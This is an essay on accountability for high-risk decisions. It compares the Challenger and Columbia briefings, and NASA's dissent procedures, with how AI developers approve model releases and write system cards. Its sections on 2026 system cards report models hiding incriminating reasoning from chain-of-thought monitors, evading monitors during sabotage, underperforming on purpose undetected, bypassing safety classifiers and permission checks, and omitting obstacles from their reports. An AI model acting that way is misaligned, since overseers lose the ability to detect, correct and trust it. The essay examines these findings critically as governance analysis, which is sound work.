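After the formal reviews, contractors gave their approval orally. Jesse Moore polled their representatives at the L-1 meeting, and each had to say that the company's hardware was ready. McDonald and Kilminster took turns representing Thiokol at Kennedy, and it was McDonald's turn for Challenger's launch. In his experience, contractors had also settled any later problems orally.

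### The teleconference of 27 January

Robert Ebeling phoned McDonald from Utah that afternoon and told him about the engineers' worries. McDonald asked for a recommended minimum launch temperature, with reasons, and wanted Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, to be involved. He said this should be an engineering decision, not a program management one.

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Florida time and linked Thiokol in Utah with Marshall and Kennedy. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some handwritten, and the page with their conclusions arrived during the call. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the joint's seals, described what he had seen after flight 51-C in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest for any launch so far. Gas had got past the primary rings in two joints and blackened the grease behind them, along an 80-degree arc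 in one joint and a 110-degree arc in the other. He compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

The evidence had gaps. The second-worst case of gas getting past a ring was on flight 61-A, at 75°F (24°C), the warmest launch in Thiokol's data. A motor fired on the ground at 36°F (2°C) had shown no damage, although McDonald pointed out that technicians had first filled the holes in its putty by hand. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

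Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not support a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that the data did not change the 1982 Critical Items List's case for flying, which already assumed that only one ring would work. He also objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He told the Commission that the existing rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F (−1°C) but no minimum for the joint. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C), below the air temperature limit.

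Mulloy later accepted that he might have used some of the words in his best-known remark, a question about whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had worked with Hardy for 25 years and told the Commission that Hardy meant what he said. At this point Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its objection.

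At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted half an hour. It is unclear whether Marshall had asked for it. McDonald first told the Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, but later in February he could not recall whether Thiokol had volunteered to do so. Mulloy denied giving any such direction.

In Utah, the engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Tests in which a ring had still sealed with a cut 0.125 inches (3.2 mm) deep reassured Jerald Mason, the senior manager present. He said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Kilminster, Lund and a fourth manager,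 Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend the launch.

Lund told the Commission that Marshall had reversed the usual burden of proof. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol could not. McDonald, who was in Florida, noticed the same reversal. Thiokol also had money at stake. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that its contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and imposed a $10 million penalty for a delay caused by the boosters. McDonald had been at Marshall the week before, negotiating a further contract. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

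Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody did. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers in the room, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying that some of them disagreed.

### The signed fax

Hardy asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing. As the company's senior representative at Kennedy, McDonald assumed he would have to sign it. According to his notes, which the Commission published, he told Mulloy that he would not sign and that the letter would have to come from the plant in Utah. Kilminster agreed to write it.

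McDonald testified that a written recommendation at that stage was not normal. Mulloy said he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that this would have been odd because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. They may both be right, since the request for a written recommendation came after those documents were complete.

McDonald's account of his refusal became more dramatic over time. In February 1986 he testified that the decision belonged to the engineers who understood the problem best, and that nobody had overruled him. A KPBS obituary (2021) recounts his later view that signing would have risked seven lives and refusing would have risked his career. The 1986 notes give some support to both versions. In them, he leaves the assessment to the engineers but also tells Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch if he were in charge. He said he would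 not want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry.

The fax arrived at 11:27 p.m. by McDonald's account, or about 11:45 by the Commission's. Only Kilminster had signed it. In it, Thiokol acknowledged that cold would make the rings harder, but treated the evidence on temperature as inconclusive and set no minimum temperature. Thiokol's managers had two main reasons for going ahead. They believed that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. The second reason relied on a backup that, under NASA's own rating, managers were not supposed to have counted on since 1982. It also depended on the rings sealing before the joint opened, which Boisjoly doubted.

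The fax was very useful evidence because it tied an argument to a name. The next morning's dispute about ice on the launch pad produced no comparable document. Rockwell, which built the Orbiter, worried that loose ice might damage it. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, recalled telling NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, remembered that Glaysher would not give an unqualified "go" but did not ask for a delay. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's Shuttle division, testified that the company had considered the launch unsafe. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. If NASA had asked for a signed statement, Rockwell would have had to commit to specific wording before the launch.

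The fax may have made the launch more likely by making the dispute look settled. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed launching below 53°F. He told the Commission that he did not pass this on to Moore or Aldrich because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not matter much. Mulloy and Reinartz had phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss rough seas and ice, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered this a Level III issue that his project had resolved and that needed no waiver. The fax did not show that McDonald had declined to sign it or that Boisjoly and Thompson still objected.

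### What happened to the people involved

Thiokol reassigned Lund, according to WGBH's *Your letters helped Challenger shuttle engineer shed 30 years of guilt* (2016). By the June 1986 congressional hearings, Kilminster was still a vice president, but someone else was running booster programs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Forgotten Lessons of Challenger Seen as Haunting NASA*, Kilminster, by then retired, said he thought about the accident nearly every day. Mulloy left NASA in 1986. Nobody appears to have faced criminal charges over the launch.

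The people who objected also suffered, and Axios' *unheard whistles* (2026) says that leading the call for a delay "cost them dearly". McDonald told the Commission at a closed hearing that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The company then moved him to what he called a "non-job job", according to Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016). Members of Congress threatened to cut Thiokol off from NASA contracts if it punished the engineers who had spoken out, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

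Boisjoly left the industry. His curriculum vitae, in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, refers to a "destroyed career" and an industry blackball, which he overcame by working for himself. He gave more than 550 lectures on ethics and related subjects and won an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1988. Ebeling blamed himself for most of his remaining 30 years. In 2016, McDonald told Ebeling that without his phone call, nobody would have had a chance to stop the launch.

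Congress, not his refusal to sign, protected McDonald at work, and it could do so only because his testimony had made the dispute known.

### Who signs for an AI release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Sam Altman is the chief executive, but the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose whether he or a designate approved a particular model, or require either of them to sign anything. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, Amelia Glaese explained the finding to reporters, but that does not mean she accepted the risk.

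The section of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on who is responsible for managing risk names two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors also oversee the largest risks for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The document lists several officials who can propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, but gives only their titles.

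Under Anthropic's May 2025 procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and outsiders could identify both. Dario Amodei was chief executive, and the company had announced in October 2024 that co-founder Jared Kaplan would become Responsible Scaling Officer. At Google DeepMind, an investigator would first have to find out which of the company's councils had met, and then who was on it and how they had voted.

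None of the three companies seems to have published a framework or system card that names the person who accepted the residual risk of a particular model. Staff may well sign internal documents, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

California's SB 53 puts its duties and penalties on AI developers, as do the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. The European rules apply to the company that provides the model. None of these laws appears to make an executive personally answerable for deciding to release a model. Individuals are still subject to general law, so an executive who lied to investors about a model's safety could still face a fraud case.

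### Whether naming people would help

The main argument for naming people is that they think harder about a decision if they will have to defend it. McDonald is an example, because he was imagining the board of inquiry when he refused to sign. Kilminster is a counterexample, because he had signed for the boosters many times and did so again even though he knew that his engineers objected.

A 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock helps explain the difference. They found that having to justify a decision improves people's thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion, and when they answer to a well-informed audience that is interested in how they decided and whose views they don't know. People who already know what the audience wants tend to drift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.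 On 27 January, Thiokol's managers knew what Marshall wanted before they went off the line, and Hardy asked for the written recommendation only after they had changed their minds.

An employee who signs off on an AI model is in a similar position if the only person who reads their reasons is a chief executive who wants to release it. The signature would probably do more good if the employee knew from the start of testing that an outside auditor would read those reasons.

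One objection is that signatures encourage defensive paperwork, and American financial law offers some evidence. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and those who wilfully certify false ones can go to prison for up to 20 years. Many companies responded by having lower-level managers sign supporting certificates, which can expose a problem early but can also give top executives an excuse. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health-care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. One trial can't show whether the rule made other executives more careful.

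Another objection is that a name invites scapegoating. The fax has only Kilminster's signature, but four managers made the decision, Marshall had pushed for it, and both organisations had been accepting O-ring damage for years. Someone who read only the fax would blame Kilminster alone. Leaving names off does not prevent scapegoating, because Thiokol also demoted a man who had refused to sign. AI developers could also expose junior staff to harassment by publishing their names. They could instead give those names to an auditor or regulator and publish only the name of the executive who accepted the risk.

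At OpenAI, the executive who signs might be Altman every time, so investigators would learn little about a particular model from his signature. They would learn more from the signatures on the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, because each signer would be vouching for specific evidence, as Kilminster did for the boosters. The form would also need a space to record refusals, because when McDonald would not sign, Thiokol found someone else to do it.

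## How risk is briefed: slides at NASA and system cards at AI developers

The people who approve a launch or a release usually work from summaries that others have prepared. In January 2003 the managers of Columbia's last flight decided that a foam strike was harmless after a briefing that left out most of the engineers' doubts. The documents AI developers publish about the risks of their systems are much longer than NASA's slides, but developers mostly publish them after making the release decision.

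### The foam analysis of January 2003

Launch film showed foam hitting Columbia's left wing, but not what damage it did. One camera lost track of the Shuttle, one was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and one captured only the top of the wing, according to the accident board's account published by Spaceflight Now. So a group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, had to calculate the damage.

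Their main tool was Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile will dig into the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It uses the projectile's size, density and speed, and the tile's strength and density. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with small projectiles, and they normally used it for small debris such as ice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Boeing engineer who ran Crater for this flight had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of debris.

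The team estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches (31 litres). The test pieces had been 3 cubic inches (0.05 litres), so the foam was 640 times as large. At the same speed and density, it would carry 640 times the energy. Nobody had checked whether a formula fitted to small pieces would still work for large ones.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But the overestimates in those tests were poor evidence about a piece 640 times larger.

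The front edge of the wing was made of carbon panels, not tiles. The team had a different formula for these panels, based on ice, which predicted a hole if the ice hit at more than 15 degrees. The team estimated that the foam had hit at an angle of up to 21 degrees, but judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. In a test after the accident, a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) piece of foam made a hole about 16 inches (41 cm) across in one of these panels.

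On 24 January the team presented its slides to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. He then summarised them orally for the Mission Management Team. He said that the size of the debris and where it had hit were very uncertain, but that the analysis did not point to a burn-through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether this meant there would be no catastrophic damage and perhaps some tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. Neither of them mentioned how far the foam was outside the range of the tests.

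### Tufte and the slide

The team's most famous slide is titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" here means Crater tended to predict too much damage. The comparison between 1,920 and 3 cubic inches is in the last line, in small type under a bullet point about the test data.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed the slide in its report with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his books on presenting data. He made several criticisms, which he later expanded in an essay called *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*:

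- The title reassures the reader, while the fact that undermines it comes last.
- "Significant" or "significantly" appears five times with no fixed meaning. It describes both the energy needed to break a tile's coating and the damage that might follow.
- The foam has different names in different lines, so a hurried reader might not realise that they are all about the same thing.
- The engineers gave both volumes but did not divide one by the other, so the number 640 is not on the slide.

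The Board also criticised NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". Its investigators had repeatedly received slides when they expected technical reports. Explanations and supporting evidence dropped out as information moved up the hierarchy, and the Board thought a senior manager could easily read this slide without realising that it was about a threat to life. Tufte called the Board's passage astonishing and added that "serious analysis requires serious tools" in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), a post on his website.

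### Whether the slide caused the misjudgement

There is a good case that the slide did not change the outcome. Two days before the briefing, managers had turned down requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, so they had formed their view without the slide. The engineers had also concluded, with caveats, that the foam did not threaten the crew. The slide was about tiles, and the fatal hole was in a carbon panel, so even a perfect version would not have revealed it.

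The managers had taken a similar view in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster during STS-112. NASA had formally classified earlier losses of this kind as in-flight anomalies, but program managers gave this one the lower status of an "action", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. They first set the deadline for dealing with it after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's. NASA also used the term "in-family" for anomalies within its engineers' experience. Someone told that a foam strike was in-family would probably worry less, although the Shuttle's design did not allow for any such strikes.

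The slide would still have given managers a reason to reconsider the pictures if it had carried a title such as "Foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested". But its faults were its title and the order of its points, and a technical paper can also have a reassuring title and a misleading abstract. A paper would mainly have made it harder to omit the reasoning that led from the test data to the word "conservatism".

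### O-ring damage on its way up

Information about the booster joints had shrunk in a similar way. After the cold launch of flight 51-C in January 1985, Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis for the next mission's reviews. It warned that low temperature made gas more likely to get past a ring, and that the next flight could behave the same way. By the headquarters review on 21 February, the Commission found, only a brief entry remained, which called the damage an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy". The entry left out the warning about temperature. It also cited redundancy even though NASA had stopped counting on the field joint's backup ring in 1982.

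A briefing could also mislead with an accurate number. Jesse Moore recalled hearing in July 1985 that the secondary O-ring on flight 51-B had eroded by "some 10 or 12 percent", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The figure was correct, but Marshall had projected only a little over 1 percent, and without that comparison the damage sounded minor.

Moore also heard that a leak check at higher pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion, and he left the review believing that the project had closed the matter. Apparently nobody told him that the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty. The Commission concluded that he was "obviously misled", but not deliberately.

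More detail did not always help. On 19 August 1985, engineers from Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a long briefing on the joints. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem, but also wrote that it was safe to keep flying if technicians did the leak check properly. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. NASA flew five more missions before Challenger's last, so top officials could have evidence of a serious problem and still act on the engineers' conclusion that it was safe to fly.

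### Two system cards from September 2026

AI developers publish long reports rather than slides. Anthropic's system card of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, including a four-page summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has well over 70 pages and starts with a seven-point overview.

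Anthropic begins the body of its card with the catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy, then covers cybersecurity, misuse, agent behaviour, alignment, model welfare and finally capabilities. OpenAI begins with everyday safety, such as how Astra handles requests about self-harm. Its Preparedness Framework assessment starts on page 71, according to the PDF's contents list.

This table shows where some of the most important findings appear:

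| Developer and finding | Place in the summary | Start of the relevant section |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk from misalignment is now "low rather than very low" | Page 2 | Page 42 |
| Anthropic: a test of running influence campaigns gave a worrying score | Page 3 | Page 79 |
| Anthropic: the model is less honest under pressure | Page 4 | Page 122 |
| Anthropic: the model may be harder to monitor | Page 4 | Page 131 |
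| OpenAI: Astra reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity | First of seven points | Page 71 |
| OpenAI: Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Fifth of seven points | Page 43 |

Both summaries therefore include bad news, which is better than the Columbia slide's title. They are less clear about the decision to release. Each company announces the release first and then presents its findings. Anthropic gives a conclusion for each type of risk, but its table of contents lists no section on how it decided to release the model, although its April card for Claude Mythos Preview had one called "Release decision process". OpenAI's overview lists stronger protections against cyberattacks but does not state that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the test in its framework.

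OpenAI has since improved the order. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts the Preparedness assessment directly after a section on use inside the company, so readers reach it much sooner.

### Following a finding from the body to the summary

Astra's monitorability is a good example because it affects one of OpenAI's main safeguards. OpenAI monitors the model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The body of the card has a section of almost 30 pages on how well this works. It covers tests in ordinary conditions, tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

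This is the fifth point in the overview, and it opens with the plain statement that monitorability "has decreased". Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to do badly on a test on purpose, it could avoid detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI published the overview as a separate post on launch day, so people could read this without opening the card.

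The overview loses some detail. "Sometimes" could mean one attempt in fifty or one in two. OpenAI also suggests that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because it saw no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This is weak evidence, since successful hiding would be hard to detect. The fourth point presents monitoring as an extra layer of protection, and a reader who stopped there would not learn that Astra can get past it.

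OpenAI reasonably cautions that the results come largely from tests in which staff told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a monitor is meant for cases where good behaviour fails, so the finding counts against rating it 1R.

Anthropic reported a similar result less prominently, in the last sentence of the summary's long passage on alignment, after a comparison of scores on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

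Summaries can also contradict the body of the document. In June 2026 the summary of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication. The error was in one of the card's main conclusions, though it overstated Anthropic's estimate of the risk rather than playing it down.

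Safety comes later in launch posts. Anthropic's November post on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers performance, coding, cybersecurity and science before safety and alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, safety comes second to last, just before pricing. OpenAI does disclose in the post that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, a problem the system card covers in its own section.

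### Results that are hard to interpret

OpenAI's overview uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times in its seven points, a habit Tufte would recognise. Its only measurement of Astra's behaviour is that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview does not give either model's number of flags, so readers cannot tell whether Astra received about 10 or about 1,000.

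Sometimes the body of a system card supports the wording of its overview. In the overview, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. The overview would be more informative if it gave those two failure rates instead of the word "significantly."

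A small percentage can also represent many cases. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. The summary does not give the total number of monitored outputs, but if it were 100 million, there could be almost 10,000 cases.

The influence campaign test is the closest parallel to Crater. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. NASA's engineers also had an alarming result from a tool they distrusted. Anthropic handled it better, because calling the result "inconclusive" left open the possibility of danger,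 whereas describing Crater's result in terms of "conservatism" suggested that the true damage was smaller. But Anthropic still had to decide what to do about manipulation without a conclusive test.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had. Without that, readers can see that the model is improving but not how close it is to the threshold. The 15 days are also the graders' estimate rather than a measurement of a group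 working without the model.

### Studies of how well developers report

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose information about their models, including the training data and the effects after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the evidence supports its conclusion, so a company could score well with a poorly argued system card.

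The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 and concluded that the companies mostly failed to explain why their test results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were not dangerous. This was one person's reading, but the complaint is specific enough for anyone to check against a system card.

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. They first consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer following the standard would explain how a test relates to a real threat, how staff got the best performance out of the model, how people performed on the same test, and how the result affected the company's conclusion. The last two items would address much of Mowshowitz's complaint.

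Products built on models can have even less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. A long system card for the underlying model may not cover what an agent does with the tools and permissions a product gives it.

### Whom the documents inform

NASA's engineers made their slides for managers who had yet to decide, while a system card usually explains a decision the company has already made. On 1 September, two days before Astra's card came out, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the model soon and would give more details of its tests in the card at launch. A card can still inform later decisions, such as whether a hospital should use the model or how the company handles its next model.

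This makes some omissions less serious. If a caveat is missing from the card, Altman may still have seen it before he or a designate approved the release. But a caveat may also appear in the card without the approvers having seen it. OpenAI updated Astra's card on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Outsiders can't tell whether the people who approved the release had read a similar warning six days earlier.

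The material that decision-makers receive inside a company is a closer match to the Columbia briefing. At OpenAI, this includes the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report that go to the Safety Advisory Group, and any summary of them that the leadership reads. A short summary for executives could have the same faults as the slide, even if the 70 or 200 pages behind it are good.

Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders a partial view of this material. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report goes through each danger, the models involved, their behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also covers an unreleased model, which a system card for a public release would not need to include. That model scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. However, the public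 version is redacted, and it covers the company's risks in general rather than serving as the briefing for one decision.

A developer could keep a dated copy of the summary its decision-maker read, even without publishing it. An investigator could then compare that copy with the underlying tests and the public system card. The Columbia board could make this kind of comparison because it had the engineers' analysis, their slides and a transcript of what McCormack told Ham.

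## Recording dissent before the decision

The fax Thiokol sent the night before Challenger's launch did not mention the engineers who still objected. NASA now has a formal procedure for recording such an objection and appealing to higher management. OpenAI and Anthropic let staff raise concerns, but neither seems to have published a procedure for attaching a reviewer's objection to a release decision.

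### Technical authority after Columbia

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle program controlled both the engineers and the safety staff who were meant to check it. Staff had trouble getting dissenting opinions up through NASA's hierarchy, even though they could report safety problems anonymously. The Board contrasted this with Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, whose leaders asked for minority opinions. If nobody there disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves.

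The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed an independent technical authority that would control the Shuttle's requirements and waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify launch readiness for itself. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, a project manager like Lawrence Mulloy probably could not have lifted a launch constraint six times on his own authority.

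NASA adopted a less centralised version. Its May 2025 requirements for space flight programs include technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They get their power from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and their funding from outside the program they check. If a decision leaves a safety risk, the responsible technical authorities must formally concur. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent, and the manager in charge must formally accept the risk.

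The separation is incomplete, because the program manager must agree to the appointment of the program's own engineering authority. The manager can also go ahead "at risk" while more senior officials settle a disagreement, as long as the next level up knows.

### How a formal dissent works

When members of a NASA team assess a decision, they can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA (2023) describes a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with something the dissenter thinks is not in NASA's best interests. The disagreement must be important enough for higher managers to review, and merely preferring another option does not qualify. An older set of training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, warns that a dissent is "a big deal."

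The procedure has five main steps:

1. The dissenter documents the objection, in coordination with the other side, and informs managers at least two levels above the original decision.
2. If there is time, the two sides write a joint statement. It contains the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each side has to approve it.
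3. Managers at the next level decide, document the decision and send it to the dissenter.
4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.
5. The program keeps the decision in its permanent record.

In urgent cases the two sides can argue orally, but every affected organisation must be represented, managers two levels up must have advance notice, and the paperwork must be completed afterwards. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to use this rule in 1986, their objection should have reached the program manager before the launch.

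The joint statement is probably the most useful step, because it stops a manager from summarising a dissenter's case badly and makes the dissenter separate facts from judgement. The procedure's weakness is the second of the three choices. Someone who disagrees but supports the decision need not record the disagreement, so the files will tend to understate how much there was.

Under NASA's plan for certifying commercial crew flights, anyone in the program can dissent at any time before or during a review. Board members must make sure the board knows about each dissent and discusses it. Staff log the dissent against the specific readiness statement it disputes. NASA also keeps the signed poll, an audio recording of the meeting, and minutes detailed enough for someone to follow the "decision logic".

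### STS-121: two "no-go" votes and a launch

The best-known test of these ideas came in June 2006, before the second Shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. During the first flight, in July 2005, a one-pound (0.45 kg) piece of foam had come off a ramp on the external tank. NASA removed that type of ramp. It kept the smaller ice/frost ramps, which were foam covering 37 metal fittings on the tank, because a new design had failed in a wind tunnel.

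A safety panel at Marshall rejected the analysis of these ramps by Lockheed Martin, which built the tank. Bergin (2006), in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, quotes the panel's findings. The company had compared past foam losses with a limit of 0.08 pounds (36 g), but this limit reflected what the manufacturing process could achieve. The panel thought the safe limit for the Shuttle was closer to 0.004 pounds (2 g), while Marshall's engineers estimated that pieces of up to 0.23 pounds (100 g) might break off. The panel wanted NASA to rate the danger "probable/catastrophic" and said flying would require a waiver.

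NASA did give the ramps that rating, and STS-121 became the first Shuttle mission to fly with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk. Harwood (2006) explains in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the rating meant catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" meant an even chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 1 in 145 per flight, or 11 percent over 17 flights.

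At the readiness review, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese declined to concur with the launch. They signed the certificate of flight readiness, adding by hand that they were "no-go" but did not object to the flight, because the ramps did not threaten the crew. Administrator Michael Griffin, who attended the review, accepted the risk. If foam damaged the Orbiter, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another Shuttle fetched them.

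O'Connor had a reasonable explanation for the two handwritten notes, which seem contradictory and could be read cynically as protecting both men whatever happened. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin was already in the room, so the objection and the appeal took place together. O'Connor also told reporters that he had voted "no-go" partly to make sure Griffin made the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

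Griffin's argument had a gap, because the rescue Shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor conceded there would be no time to change them. Griffin was also under schedule pressure, since NASA had to finish the station before the Shuttle retired in 2010. He said openly that he was risking the program and would not want to continue it after another major accident.

Discovery flew in July 2006 despite the dissent and landed safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about a risk of perhaps 1 in 145. The dissent moved the decision from the program's managers to the head of the agency, who had to defend it in public. NASA released the review documents within days. If Discovery had been lost, investigators would have known from the start who had accepted the risk, who had disagreed, and why.

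### Starliner in 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, to the space station in June 2024 for a planned visit of about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and controllers recovered four. NASA then spent more than two months deciding whether they should return in Starliner. According to SpaceNews, ground tests showed that a Teflon seal could swell with heat and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing remained confident, but NASA's engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

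In early August the program's control board failed to agree. *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner* (Cowing, 2024) quotes a report in which Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said, "We heard enough voices that the decision was not clear." On 24 August, at the agency-level review where NASA hears any formal dissents, its representatives voted unanimously to bring Starliner back empty. Williams and Wilmore came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

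The decision looks even better in hindsight. During Starliner's descent, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one for that direction of control. According to NASA's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), anyone on board would have died if that one had failed too.

On 1 August, during the debate, Kent Rominger, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that the culture "appears to be healthy" and that people were speaking up. NASA's report, published in February 2026, is much harsher. Investigators interviewed 66 people for its section on the organisation. Several described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the program's leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's managers had complained of the same reversal in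 1986.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the report's passage on dissent. The leaders of the program and of Boeing seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, which led others to stay silent. NASA's technical authorities felt their views were undervalued or ignored, and it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the decision. Relations improved later in the mission, after Boeing replaced some key staff.

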